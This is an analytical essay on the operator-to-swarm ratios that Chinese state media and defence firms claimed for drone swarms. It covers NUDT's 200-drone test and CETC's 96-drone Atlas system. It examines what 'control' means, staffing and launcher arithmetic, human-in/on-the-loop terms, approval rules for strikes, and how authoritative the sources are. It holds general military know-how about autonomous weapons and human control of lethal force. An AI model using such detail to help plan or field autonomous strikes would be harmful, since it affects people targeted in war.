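# One operator, many drones: operator-to-swarm ratios in Chinese military writing

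## What does an operator-to-swarm ratio measure?

An operator-to-swarm ratio is the number of drones under one human operator. Writers put the operator first, as in 1:96 or 1:200. Such ratios appear in Chinese reporting on drone swarms, groups of drones that exchange information and coordinate with one another. Chinese authors call a swarm 蜂群 (literally "bee swarm") or 集群 ("cluster").

China has worked on unmanned military aircraft since the early 1960s, when the Beijing Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics began to develop a remotely controlled target aircraft, the Changkong-1, but swarms came much later. In *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, written for the American research organisation CNA, Ditter (2025) surveys recent Chinese defence writing. He calls China a relative latecomer to autonomous drones and says rapid development began in 2021. The Chinese writers he surveys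 describe a move from large single aircraft to smaller, networked ones. The advantages they list include sending fewer soldiers to the most dangerous places and training drone operators more easily.

The best-known ratio comes from a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. China Central Television (CCTV) reported the test on 20 January 2026, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026). Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, quotes CCTV's claim that "even a single person can control" a group of over 200 fixed-wing drones, launched from several vehicles at the same time. English-language coverage paraphrased this as a "single soldier", but the people in the footage were researchers. An engineer who helped build the software might not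 manage the same number of aircraft as a soldier who learned to use it on a course.

The larger difficulty is that "control" can mean at least four things here: that 200 drones are in the air, that one person watches them on a screen, that one person gives them their tasks, or that one person approves their strikes.

### Four readings of "one person, 200 drones"

The number of drones in the air is the easiest figure to establish but the least informative about the operator. It depends on launchers, radio links and software that keeps the aircraft from colliding. In May 2021, as Ditter recounts, CCTV reported that China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned electronics and defence company, had tested a launcher for up to 200 fixed-wing drones. Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, a professor at the Air Force Command College, told the broadcaster that this was a very important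 step towards a "true swarm", so on his account the ability to launch 200 drones did not yet amount to having one. The 2026 claim is also about launching, since that is the only detail CCTV attached to the number 200 in the quoted line.

Watching drones is a different activity. According to Rediff, the NUDT footage showed researchers monitoring the live status of multiple drones from a screen, but Rediff does not give the number of drones each researcher followed. A screen can easily show 200 icons, but the person in front of it may not notice what any particular icon is doing.

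Most engineers probably have tasking in mind. An operator might mark an area on a map and order a swarm of 200 drones to search it. Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT, told CCTV that each drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones form a swarm through interconnection and "autonomous negotiation". If so, the human supplies the goal and the software turns it into 200 separate jobs. The ratio counts the aircraft that receive an order, but the operator could have made only one decision.

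Of the possible readings of the ratio, approval of strikes matters most for human control over force, and the number of drones is a poor guide to it. An engagement is one attack on one target, by one drone or several. In an engagement review, a human examines a particular target before the attack and has a real chance to refuse. In the swarm that CCTV described, some drones scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack, so there would be fewer engagements than drones. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of the 200 carry warheads and attack in pairs, making 30 engagements. An operator who reviewed every target would make 30 decisions, perhaps within a few minutes. An operator who released the whole attack with a single order would make one, and an operator who only watched would make none. A broadcaster could describe all three as controlling 200 drones. Neither the quoted line nor Xiang's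 remarks, as Rediff relays them, mention who approves a strike.

The same ambiguity is more pronounced in CETC's publicity for its own swarm. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports both the company's claim that one person can control 96 drones and a statement by engineers on state television that the drones "operate entirely on their own without human controls". The two statements conflict if read literally, but they are consistent if "control" in the company's claim means setting the mission and "controls" in the engineers' statement means flying the aircraft. On that interpretation, the ratio is high because the operator does so little for each drone.

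### The operator and the crew

A ratio of 1:200 also leaves out nearly everyone involved, because it counts only the people at the controls. Other people drive the launch vehicles, load the drones, fuel or charge them, repair them, maintain the data links and give the operator orders. A staffing ratio divides the number of drones by the number of all these people, including the operators.

The operator ratio and the staffing ratio can differ widely. Ditter cites a 2020 report from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics on a CETC test in which one ground vehicle could launch 48 fixed-wing drones at a time. At that capacity, 200 drones need five vehicles. NUDT may have used larger or smaller ones, but CCTV did refer to "multiple vehicles". The coverage of NUDT's test includes no staffing figures, so this example uses invented ones: a crew of three for each vehicle and ten more people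 for maintenance and command. With 15 crew, ten others and one operator, there are 26 people for 200 drones. The operator ratio is 1:200 and the staffing ratio is about 1:8.

In general, if N is the number of drones, k the number that one vehicle launches, c the crew of a vehicle and s the maintenance and command staff, the number of drones per person is

N ÷ (1 + c × N/k + s),

with N/k rounded up to a whole vehicle. Better software can double N without adding an operator. It does not halve the number of vehicles. In the example, 400 drones need nine vehicles and 27 crew, and if the other staff double to 20, the total is 48 people. The operator ratio has gone from 1:200 to 1:400, while the staffing ratio has barely moved and still stands at about 1:8. An army that wants to save manpower would have to work on launching, recovery and repair, about which the operator ratio is silent.

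Chinese authors credit drones with keeping soldiers out of the most dangerous places and with reducing the number of soldiers needed overall, but a demonstration with one person at a console doesn't establish either advantage. The first depends on where the crews are, and a swarm with a large crew far behind the front could achieve it. The second depends on the staffing ratio.

### What makes a group of drones a swarm

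Drones flying together may each have their own pilot. *当无人机拥有群体智能,会有怎样的作战优势?* (Zhang Yan and Wang Le, 2021), an article in the newspaper PLA Daily on the combat advantages of drones with collective intelligence, divides drone groups into three types by how the aircraft coordinate.

Zhang and Wang call one type a pseudo-swarm (伪集群). People on the ground fly the drones separately, and the aircraft exchange no information. The group looks like a swarm, but its only advantage is its numbers. They give the example of several hundred simulated attacks that the US Navy ran in 2016 against its Aegis ship-defence system. When eight drones attacked together, the defences struggled to distribute their fire and about 2.8 drones got through on average, even though the aircraft did not coordinate with each other.

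In a centralised swarm (集中式集群), a command centre on the ground directs every drone, and the drones do not interact with one another. Zhang and Wang include in this category an American flight in November 2020, in which ground software organised Avenger drones for about two hours, and a 2018 attack by Syrian opposition forces on a Russian air base with 13 fixed-wing drones. The Russians responded with electronic warfare and gunfire or missiles, capturing six drones and shooting down seven. Zhang and Wang see the link to the ground as the weakness of a centralised swarm, because the whole group can no longer fight if an enemy cuts it.

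A distributed swarm (分布式集群) has no central controller. The drones share information and use it to coordinate their behaviour. The example given is an American test, dated to 2017 by Zhang and Wang, in which three F/A-18 fighters released 103 drones that then changed formation in flight. Zhang and Wang regard this type as the main direction of development. Of the three types, only this one fully meets the definition of a swarm as a group whose members exchange information with one another, although they also use 集群 (swarm) for the centralised type.

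The meaning of the ratio depends on how the drones are controlled. If eight pilots fly eight drones, the ratio is 1:1, and a ninth drone needs more human piloting. In a centralised group, one person beside the ground computer can direct as many aircraft as the software and the link can handle, and can in principle stop all of them through that link. In a distributed group, the aircraft coordinate with each other, so the human sets no obvious limit on their number, and they may carry on after losing contact with the operator. A very high ratio is therefore evidence, if anything, about the software and the links between drones, and only indirectly about the operator.

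### In, on and outside the loop

Chinese authors have their own vocabulary for the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. Li Jiafu set out a three-level scheme in a 2018 article in *China Military Science*, a journal of the PLA's Academy of Military Science.

| Level | What the drone does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop (人在环中) | Responds to remote control | Controls the drone throughout |
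| Human-on-the-loop (人在环上) | Acts on preset instructions | Intervenes when necessary, including for strikes |
| Human-outside-the-loop (人在环外) | Carries out combat tasks from its own understanding of the commander's intent | Supplies the intent |

Li's terms may mislead English readers because they are familiar from English-language debate about autonomous weapons. In that debate, a human is usually "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until a person has approved the attack, regardless of who or what flies the aircraft. Li's "in the loop" is narrower because it requires continuous remote control. For example, if a drone takes off, navigates and finds a target by itself, then waits for a person to authorise the strike, many English-speaking writers would call it human-in-the-loop. Under Li's scheme it is human-on-the-loop, because the drone acts on preset instructions and the human steps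 in for the strike.

The phrase "on the loop" does not show whether a Chinese author would keep human approval of strikes, although an American reader may assume that the author has given it up. Li's category covers both swarms that need a person to authorise every strike and swarms whose strikes proceed unless a person stops one that looks wrong, because either arrangement could count as intervention "when necessary".

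One person cannot steer 200 aircraft at once by remote control, so a ratio of 1:200 rules out Li's "in the loop". The ratio does not show whether the operator is "on the loop" or "outside the loop". "On the loop" is close to what engineers call supervisory control, in which a human sets goals, watches and intervenes while software flies the aircraft. Chinese writers describe a related idea for commanders, "command by intervention", in which the commander lets unmanned systems act and steps in only at chosen moments.

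### Which Chinese sources carry authority

Li's scheme is one author's proposal in a prestigious journal, not a regulation. Chinese texts on swarms vary considerably in how far they commit the PLA.

The defence white papers, which state government policy, rank highest, along with *Science of Military Strategy*, a treatise that PLA institutions have published in several editions. Next is *China Military Science*, whose articles show what the PLA's theorists are debating at a high level. PLA Daily follows. It is the armed forces' own newspaper, but a feature such as Zhang and Wang's explains a technology to readers and does not tell units how to fight. Technical journals and patents rank lower still, because an engineer can publish a control method or patent a console that no unit ever adopts. State television and company publicity rank last.

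A document's title can be misleading about its standing. In 2018 the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC issued a "white paper" on unmanned aircraft, which Ditter cites for the company's goal of reaching world-class levels in key drone technology by 2035. It is a corporate document and has none of the standing of a defence white paper.

The order reflects authority, not accuracy or detail. The Nanjing report is a better source than a treatise on strategy for how many drones fit on a launch vehicle. High-level documents tend to be general. China's Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025, an authoritative state document, calls for the "development of intelligentized weapons and equipment", which is compatible with almost any number of drones per person and almost any role for the human.

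The strategic literature has the same gap. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, reviewed PLA strategy texts and found that they praise unmanned warfare but do not discuss the autonomy it needs. A ratio of 1:200 requires a great deal of autonomy. Because the most authoritative texts do not discuss it, they give no basis for reading such a ratio as a statement of how the PLA intends to fight.

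CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) concluded that Chinese writers were still debating artificial intelligence and autonomy in war, though it expected the PLA to adopt both while still looking for the right concept of operations. In 2025, Ditter found that Chinese writers apparently agreed that unmanned systems are important but were still arguing over the systems, weapons and doctrine of future wars.

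A ratio given in a broadcast may be accurate, and CCTV may have shown a test with real aircraft, but the ratio is not doctrine. CETC makes swarms and NUDT develops them, so both have a reason to publicise the largest number available, which will usually be the count of drones in the air.

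## What ratios have Chinese institutions claimed, and on what evidence?

Chinese institutions publicised mass drone launches for years before they said how many drones a single operator could control. According to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, the PLA has discussed since at least 2020 how artificial intelligence could let a single "command node" coordinate dozens of drones. A command node can be a vehicle with a whole team inside, so this goal was not yet a ratio of drones to one person.

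CETC's announcements from those years are about launchers. They include the 200-drone test that CNA's *China readies drone swarms for future war* (2025) also recounts. Another state-owned arms maker, China South Industries, brought a smaller system to the 2022 air show in Zhuhai, in southern China. The Drive's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China's Big Arms Expo* (2022) describes a light truck that holds 18 drones in separate canisters, some for reconnaissance and some with explosive charges. CETC's current launch vehicle, the Swarm-2, first appeared at the 2024 show, according to Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*.

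CETC also reportedly flew 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016, 119 in 2017 and 200 in 2018, and a PLA brigade reportedly flew 40 to 50 quadcopters in July 2021. These figures are unconfirmed, and none includes the number of operators.

Publicity about Chinese drone swarms began to mention the operator in 2026. NDTV reports NUDT's claim that one operator can control more than 200 drones, and EurAsian Times' *96 Drones, One Operator* (2026) reports the claim of 96 for Atlas, CETC's swarm system.

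| Date | Developer | Drones | Operators | Content of the demonstration | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CETC | 48 per vehicle | Not stated | Launch from a ground vehicle | Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, cited by Ditter |
| May 2021 | CETC | Up to 200 | Not stated | Launcher test | CCTV, cited by Ditter; CNA |
| 2022 | China South Industries | 18 per vehicle | Not stated | Truck launcher for the Zhuhai air show | CCTV, cited by The Drive |
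| 2024 | CETC | 48 per vehicle | Not stated | Swarm-2 launch vehicle at the Zhuhai air show | Army Recognition |
| 20 January 2026 | NUDT | More than 200 | One | Swarm test, with researchers monitoring drones on a screen | CCTV, cited by NDTV |
| 25 March 2026 | CETC | Up to 96 | One | Atlas: reconnaissance, launch and a strike on one of three similar targets | CCTV and Global Times, cited by EurAsian Times |

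CETC had already announced a launcher for 200 drones in 2021, so the new part of NUDT's claim was the single operator rather than the number of aircraft. That part also has the least evidence.

### The NUDT test

NUDT's drones took off from a ground vehicle called Swarm I. According to *200 طائرة في شبكة واحدة… الصين تفتح باب "الحرب الآلية"*, a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan, one such vehicle launches 48 drones, and several together can launch more than 200. The drones join a common network in the air. NDTV, drawing on the South China Morning Post, adds that the swarm became autonomous through long offline training in simulators and real flights.

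What Xiang Xiaojia calls "autonomous negotiation" lets the drones reassign roles and organise their movement without the operator stepping into each task, according to Al Bayan's paraphrase. If a scout failed, for example, the remaining drones could decide which of them takes over its part of the search, and the operator might learn of the change only from the screen. In the quoted remarks, Xiang did not explain how the drones reach agreement or what they do if they cannot.

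NUDT also tested the swarm under electromagnetic interference. Xiang told CCTV that drones with the university's anti-jamming algorithm could still plan their own flight paths and search an area together. Al Bayan reports that they could carry on after losing their direct link to the operator. This is useful in war, but it makes the ratio harder to interpret, because the operator cannot control any of the drones while the link is down.

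The claim about a single operator became stronger as it was repeated. CCTV's phrase "can control" describes a capability. In the quoted line, CCTV did not say that one person controlled the whole swarm during the test, or that 200 drones were in the air together. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, nevertheless reported footage of "a single operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones" and called the test a technical milestone. It named NDTV among the first outlets to report the story abroad, but NDTV describes the researchers at their screen, not a single operator.

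The claim could still be true even though several people were at a screen. Engineers often watch a test that one colleague is running, and some may have been there only to record data or stop the flight in an emergency. But the footage, as NDTV describes it, does not show who gave orders, how many orders there were or whether anyone else corrected the swarm's behaviour.

### The Atlas demonstration

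On 25 March 2026, CCTV's military channel showed the Atlas system in what state media called its first "full-process" demonstration, from reconnaissance to strike. Atlas has three types of vehicle. The Swarm-2 ground combat vehicle carries and launches 48 fixed-wing drones, the command vehicle controls up to 96 drones at once, and the support vehicle handles logistics and maintenance. The drones can carry cameras, munitions or radio relays. The launch vehicle in the footage bore CETC's logo.

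The organisers set up three very similar targets on a test range, including a command vehicle that played the part of an enemy's. Atlas carried out reconnaissance and released drones, and the system itself picked out the "enemy" command vehicle. The drones locked on to it in flight and hit it.

Accounts differ on when the system made its choice. EurAsian Times lists the identification after the launch, while Army Recognition puts it before the launcher opened. The order affects how much time would have been available for a person to check the choice, and none of the accounts mentions such a check.

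The accounts describe only one run, and a single success is weak evidence that Atlas can tell similar targets apart. A system that picked at random among three targets would be right one time in three. It would be right three times in a row only 1 time in 27, so a short series of successes would be much more informative. The accounts also omit how the command vehicle differed from the other two targets, whether the targets moved, and whether the engineers had already trained the software on the same three objects.

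As these outlets describe it, the demonstration also did not establish the 1:96 ratio. They don't report how many drones were sent against the targets or how many people were in Atlas's command vehicle. A strike on one vehicle would hardly need 96 drones. CCTV said that around 100 fast drones could quickly form a dense formation and adjust to airflow without colliding, but software on the drones, not an operator, handles collision avoidance.

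Army Recognition cites Global Times for the claim that one command *vehicle* can control 96 drones, then writes that a single *operator* can reportedly supervise the same number. The two claims are equivalent only if one person in the vehicle controls all the drones. If three people share the work, the average is 32 drones per person.

CCTV compared the arrangement to one person flying almost 100 kites on a single string. The comparison is apt because that person could pull in or let out the whole group but could not steer an individual kite.

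### Launcher arithmetic

Both ratios follow closely from the capacity of the launch vehicles. Each Swarm-2 vehicle holds 48 drones, so two hold 96, exactly the number claimed for one operator. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* likewise describes 96 as two launchers feeding into one control point. For NUDT's figure, four Swarm I vehicles would hold 192 drones, just short of 200, and the five vehicles of the earlier staffing example hold 240. A test with exactly five vehicles could therefore have involved any number from 201 to 240.

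The Swarm-2 releases one drone every three seconds to keep the aircraft safely apart. Launching all 48 drones from a full launcher takes about 144 seconds (48 × 3), or 141 seconds from the first launch to the last. The times below assume the same interval for every vehicle in a group, although the published figure is only for the Swarm-2.

| Launch vehicles | Drones | Time if all launch in parallel | Time if they launch one after another |
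|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 144 seconds | 144 seconds |
| 2 | 96 | 144 seconds | 4 minutes 48 seconds |
| 4 | 192 | 144 seconds | 9 minutes 36 seconds |
| 5 | 240 | 144 seconds | 12 minutes |

CCTV said the drones in the NUDT test were "launched simultaneously from multiple vehicles". With an interval of this kind, that can only mean that several vehicles were launching during the same period, each releasing its drones one after another. At three seconds between launches from each vehicle, two vehicles put up a drone every 1.5 seconds on average, and five put one up every 0.6 seconds. Nobody could inspect each aircraft individually at that pace, so the launch must run automatically once someone has started it.

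The early drones also have to wait for the late ones. Al Bayan gives Swarm II, the newer version from 2024, a speed of up to 100 kilometres per hour and an endurance of more than an hour. At top speed, the first drone could be 3.9 kilometres away when the last one leaves the same vehicle, unless it circles or flies more slowly while the group assembles. Waiting uses little of its endurance, since 144 seconds is only 4% of an hour.

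Wang Yunfei, a military affairs expert, told Global Times that Atlas could be used to overwhelm air defences with many drones in several waves, to circle over a target before a precise strike, and to attack deep behind the front with drones that can fly hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. The published performance figures fit the first two uses but cast doubt on the third, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour would need ten hours to cover 1,000 kilometres. EurAsian Times reports that Atlas can take drones of different sizes, so Wang may have had larger aircraft in mind, but a launcher with room for 48 small drones would probably hold fewer large ones.

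Chinese engineers treat the launcher as a constraint. *UAV swarms and their takeoff method for high-end warfare* (Zhang and Dong, 2025) compares Chinese and foreign systems that fire several drones in succession from boxes, and finds gaps in key technologies. It recommends that China build swarms from medium-sized fixed-wing drones with folding wings and a take-off weight of more than 150 kilograms. It also recommends faster launches, which depend on details such as electric motors to unfold the wings and a clutch that connects the propeller to the engine once the drone is outside the box. Forty-eight drones of 150 kilograms would weigh 7.2 tonnes, not counting the boxes and the vehicle. If a heavier design left room for only 12 drones per truck instead of 48, a swarm of 96 would need eight trucks instead of two, but a broadcaster could still give its operator-to-drone ratio as 1:96.

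### A launcher limit or a human limit?

Ninety-six drones fill exactly two launchers, which suggests that CETC derived its ratio from the equipment. The timing supports this, because CETC had a vehicle for 48 drones in 2020, about six years before it claimed that one person could control 96. The launcher's size therefore cannot have come from the 2026 demonstration. CETC may have tested operators privately before 2020 and sized the vehicles to suit them, but the published accounts contain no evidence of this.

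The limit could also lie in the command vehicle. Its radios and computers may handle at most 96 drones, in which case it would make sense to equip a unit with two launchers per command vehicle. This would still be a technical limit, and CETC would still have presented the vehicle's capacity as that of a person.

The English-language accounts of the two 2026 claims include no results from tests of how many drones one operator can handle. In such a test, researchers would give several operators 24, 48, 96 and then more drones, record missed warnings, wrong targets and slow reactions, and look for the number at which performance declined. That number would vary by operator and mission, and it would be a coincidence if it matched exactly two full launchers. The accounts also omit what the operator had to do during the mission, which largely determines how many drones a person can handle.

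The two claims are also hard to reconcile. CCTV reported a ratio of one person to more than 200 drones for NUDT in January, and one person to 96 drones for Atlas in March. With Atlas equipment, 200 drones would need five launch vehicles and three command vehicles. If each command vehicle had its own operator, the ratio would be about 1:67, a third of the NUDT figure. The university may have better software, or it may have run a simpler task on a test range. The lower number may also be the more practical one, since it belongs to a system with vehicles, a support crew and a fixed load. The difference makes it unlikely that either number is a general limit on how many drones one person can supervise.

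### Independent checks

Five or six articles on these ratios trace back to two CCTV broadcasts, so the amount of coverage can make the ratios seem better established than they are. NDTV took its report from a syndicated feed that relied on the South China Morning Post, which relied on CCTV. The Atlas reports in EurAsian Times and Army Recognition relied on CCTV and Global Times, a state-run newspaper. SlashGear points out that everything known about Atlas comes from state media and experts with ties to the state, and that nobody has independently verified its capabilities. No independent check of the NUDT figure is known either.

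The Foreign Policy Research Institute is somewhat more trusting of CETC's claim, judging that claims from China's civilian drone industry about autonomous control and swarm intelligence add some credibility to it. The civilian work makes it plausible that Chinese engineers can build swarms of this size. It is weaker evidence that one operator can control them, because a company can have excellent coordination software without having measured how many drones one person can handle. Civilian firms seeking military contracts also have reasons to exaggerate.

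In August 2026, researchers at Northwestern Polytechnical University and a subsidiary of a defence contractor set a record with 116 small underwater drones in a pool of about 50 by 20 metres. Engadget's *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* reports that the drones moved through formations for about 34 minutes without human intervention, navigating only by camera, and that Guinness World Records recognised them as the largest underwater drone swarm. The number of drones therefore has outside confirmation, and because the setting is public, readers can see that the test was far easier than one in the open sea. However, the record doesn't include an operator ratio, and Guinness did not assess whether the drones would be useful in combat.

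Uncut video could establish how many drones in the aerial swarms were flying at once, but it would be harder to verify that one operator controlled them. Outsiders would need a record of every command, including those from the launch crews and from engineers standing by to take over. A military university is unlikely to publish this, so the lack of outside confirmation is not evidence that the claims are false.

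### CETC's self-assessment

The most useful criticism of such demonstrations comes from CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, which published an article on the state of Chinese swarm technology on 6 September 2026. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarised it for Global Times. The institute warned that "hundreds of drones flying together" easily impress people, but that looking impressive is different from being effective in combat. It proposed judging swarms by five capabilities and listed China's progress and remaining gaps in each.

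| Capability | Progress, according to CETC | Remaining gap, according to CETC |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Resilience of mixed swarms across air, land and sea under enemy disruption |
| Situational awareness | Several drones pool their data to screen targets, see through camouflage and fix positions | Small targets in cluttered surroundings |
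| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and reallocate tasks | New tactics and adaptation against an opponent |
| Mission execution | Rapid deployment and support from reconnaissance to strike and damage assessment | Coordination of different vehicle types and work with several services |
| Learning | Improvement through accumulated experience and simulated opponents | Fully autonomous learning during operations |

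Most of the achievements on this list can be shown in a demonstration, such as changing formation and dividing up tasks on a test range with no opponent. The gaps appear when an enemy interferes, the surroundings are cluttered or different kinds of vehicle must work together. The Atlas test, with three targets on a range, belongs with the achievements, and its success would be little evidence of how the system would handle a command vehicle parked among dozens of civilian trucks.

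The article also fits poorly with CETC's earlier publicity. In September the institute described recovery from interference as mature for swarms of identical drones, but named resistance to jamming as a field that still needs research breakthroughs. Engineers quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute had said on state television in 2026 that "even with zero signal", the drones "still know how to complete the mission together". The engineers may have been describing a drone that finishes a planned mission after its link fails. That is easier than making a new plan when the enemy has moved and the drones cannot communicate with the ground or each other.

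As Liang presents them, none of the five capabilities concerns the operator. They do not cover how many drones each person controls, how good the operator's decisions are or how long a person needs to notice a fault. CETC's own framework for judging whether a swarm works in battle does not use a ratio, although CETC advertises Atlas with one.

The institute also criticised the industry for overlapping projects, duplicated development and too much attention to hype. It called for common standards, stronger testing and more realistic drills. Because CETC sells swarms, its admission that they have serious gaps deserves more weight than its praise of them. But the criticism may also serve the company's interests. Common standards and an end to "blind imitation" would suit a large state-owned manufacturer that already has a system on the market, and a list of unsolved problems could help it argue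 for more research funding.

### Use outside the test range

In July 2026 CCTV reported that Chinese meteorologists had used drone swarms to observe Typhoon Noul throughout its landfall, which Global Times called a first for China. This was a civilian use outside the test range, in presumably difficult weather, but nobody was trying to jam the drones or shoot them down.

There is less evidence that the PLA has put swarms into service. As of April 2025 there was no public proof that ordinary PLA units regularly used swarm systems outside trials. Later that year CNA described exercises that went beyond the developers' own tests, in which the PLA used reconnaissance swarms in amphibious landing drills and tested drone formations against targets shaped like Taiwan. CNA also wrote that the PLA had tested "and apparently fielded" uncrewed systems in the summer of 2025, but that the degree of autonomy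 of its swarms was unclear. The exercises show that commanders want to learn how to use swarms, but not that a brigade owns them, maintains them and has trained people to operate them, let alone that one person operates 96 drones.

If correct, the unconfirmed report of a brigade with 40 to 50 quadcopters in 2021 would be relevant because it concerns a military unit, whereas NUDT is a developer. But quadcopters are easier to launch and recover than fixed-wing drones, and the report would not establish how many soldiers controlled them.

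The China Aerospace Studies Institute judges that the 9th Aviation Brigade, an air force unit, has probably been validating combat methods for crewed and uncrewed aircraft that operate together, and that combat units joined this kind of work as early as 2024. Progress in this work would not show that the PLA can put one person in charge of a hundred small drones from a truck, because it involves a pilot working alongside uncrewed aircraft.

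In September 2026, CETC's institute wrote that China was speeding up the move from isolated experiments and small demonstrations to systematic deployment and large-scale use. This suggests that the move was unfinished, since a manufacturer whose swarms were already in wide service would probably have said so.

The next large public display is the sixteenth Zhuhai air show, scheduled for 7 to 13 December 2026. The advance announcements include swarm-related equipment but no new operator ratio. At a press conference on 13 October, CETC announced 550 exhibits, 73 of them military products on display for the first time. According to *第16屆中國航展亮點*, from the Hong Kong outlet HK01, the company highlighted an uncrewed early-warning aircraft and an uncrewed electronic-warfare aircraft but did not mention Atlas. According to ITHome's *我国一批自研重器将集中亮相 2026 珠海航展，首次开放海上展区静态展出海军现役舰艇*, China Electronics, a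 separate state-owned group with a similar name, plans to display, for the first time, equipment for combat with groups of different drone types. If the equipment works as advertised, it would address the mixed swarms that CETC's institute described as unfinished.

Another exhibitor, Aerospace Times Feihong, will bring an upgraded version of Hongshan, software that manages many uncrewed vehicles at once, but the announcement gives no number of vehicles per operator. The 2024 version focused on coordinated swarm flights. The new one also covers defence against drones and, according to Global Times' *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*, can connect drones with uncrewed ground vehicles and boats. The company plans to send commands from Zhuhai to a base in Inner Mongolia about 2,600 kilometres away. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told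 the newspaper that vehicles that far away must make some decisions themselves because satellite links are slow.

Three days before the 16th China Airshow opened, the state news agency Xinhua published a preview, *中国军队陆海空多型装备集中亮相第十六届中国航展* (2026), of what the army, navy and air force would bring. The air force alone is sending more than 60 pieces of equipment of 33 types. The preview mentions uncrewed and "intelligent" equipment in general terms but names no swarm system. This is only weak evidence that the services have no swarm ready to show, because a preview covers highlights and the PLA may prefer to keep some equipment out of sight.

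## How did Chinese writers turn the pilot into a supervisor?

*有人/无人机智能协同* (2024), a review of how crewed and uncrewed aircraft can work together, reports that operators at ground stations still control most drones and that some drones need two or more operators each. Lü Jinhu, Ran Maopeng, Wang Chengcai and colleagues from Beihang University in Beijing and a CETC research academy wrote the review. A ratio of one operator to 96 drones requires the operator to do a different job, and Chinese authors were describing that job about eight years before CETC advertised the ratio.

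In the late 1980s China bought a small batch of drones from Israel to find targets for artillery and correct its fire. The idea of the swarm came later, also largely from abroad. In *中國大陸無人機「集群作戰」發展之研究*, an article in a Taiwanese air force journal, Chen Jinping and Xu Mingjing (2021) trace it to American concepts of the late 1990s. By 2017, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* (2017), PLA strategists expected swarms to become semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, and crewed and uncrewed systems to fight together. These expectations are in tension, since a nearby crew can give the drones orders and a fully autonomous swarm doesn't need them.

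The need for stealth and the cost of large drones made remote piloting unattractive. Lü and colleagues point out that a crewed aircraft on a stealthy mission has to keep silent so that enemy radar does not find it early. Its pilot can hardly send constant steering commands to other aircraft. Luo Hailong, Wu Jian and Wang Xin (2019), officers of PLA Unit 66133, argue in *无人机蜂群作战的几点思考* that large, expensive drones have trouble getting through strong defences and surviving there. They define swarm warfare as quickly delivering many cheap small drones to a target area, where the drones carry out various tasks and attack together. This definition does not mention an operator. The officers call for urgent research into how the PLA should use swarms, so they evidently did not regard the matter as settled in 2019.

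### A force with humans in support

Li Jiafu's 2018 article, the source of the three loop levels, was also an early call for a force centred on unmanned systems, with humans in support. Li wrote that autonomous swarms would be the main mode of intelligent drone operations in the future.

A mechanic who repairs drones and a general who sets their objective both "support" them, but only the general decides what they attack. Chen and Xu reproduce a definition of "unmanned" that He Lei published in PLA Daily in August 2019. Under this definition, commanders and their staff are "hidden" behind the scenes, nobody is at the front or on board, and machines take over every post and action in which they can replace a person. Humans keep command but are no longer on the battlefield. However, the definition does not reserve any post for a human, so machines could also replace the staff behind the scenes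 as software improves.

According to CNA's summary of Ditter's report, writings from 2020 to 2024 show a similar range of ambition, describing drones and swarms as able to supplement, and even replace, many crewed platforms in combat. If drones replace pilots rather than supplement them, the force no longer has pilots to direct the drones and has to find supervisors elsewhere.

Li proposes leading such a force through command by intervention. The commander gives only the objective and the limits, then watches, whereas a commander normally orders each stage of an operation and the unit waits for the next order. A swarm might search a valley, divide up the targets it finds and prepare an attack without further orders. The commander could let it continue, change the objective or call it back.

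The approval rule determines what happens when the commander does nothing. Suppose a swarm proposes 30 engagements and the commander has time to examine ten. If every attack needs approval, the other 20 do not go ahead. If attacks proceed unless the commander objects, the other 20 go ahead without anyone examining them. The commander is equally busy in both cases. Command by intervention, like Li's "on the loop", is compatible with either rule.

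In Chen and Xu's compilation of mainland writing, a human "on the loop" can step in as needed and take over the right to decide, which is more demanding than a veto. Stopping an attack by 96 drones takes one decision, but a supervisor who takes over from the software must make every decision the software was making. Unless the takeover is limited to a few aircraft or to one question, such as whether to attack, the supervisor becomes a pilot again, with far too many aircraft to control.

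Senior Colonel Wang Mingliang, the Air Force Command College professor who later commented on CETC's launcher, used stronger language than Li. In *中国航展无人机展品或揭示未来空战重要作战样式* (2018), a Xinhua report on the Zhuhai air show, he said that the core of an unmanned weapon was its capacity to surpass the human brain and to judge, plan and decide for itself, and that the absence of a crew was only its surface. He compared a swarm to a group on the messaging app WeChat, whose members join as they come within reach and divide the work among themselves.

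His much more modest example was a transport drone that receives a delivery task, flies around obstacles and sets down its cargo within a metre of the intended place. A human has chosen the cargo and the destination, and the drone works out the route. Chinese authors often use "autonomous decision" (自主决策) for choices of this kind, so the phrase alone is poor evidence that an author wants software to choose what to attack.

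### Geese, bees and motherships

In 2019, Zhang Yuantao and his co-authors distinguished three kinds of drone warfare: "goose flock", "bee swarm" and "mothership". The names suggest how the aircraft relate to one another. Chen and Xu collected definitions from other mainland writers that help to show what a human still does in each arrangement.

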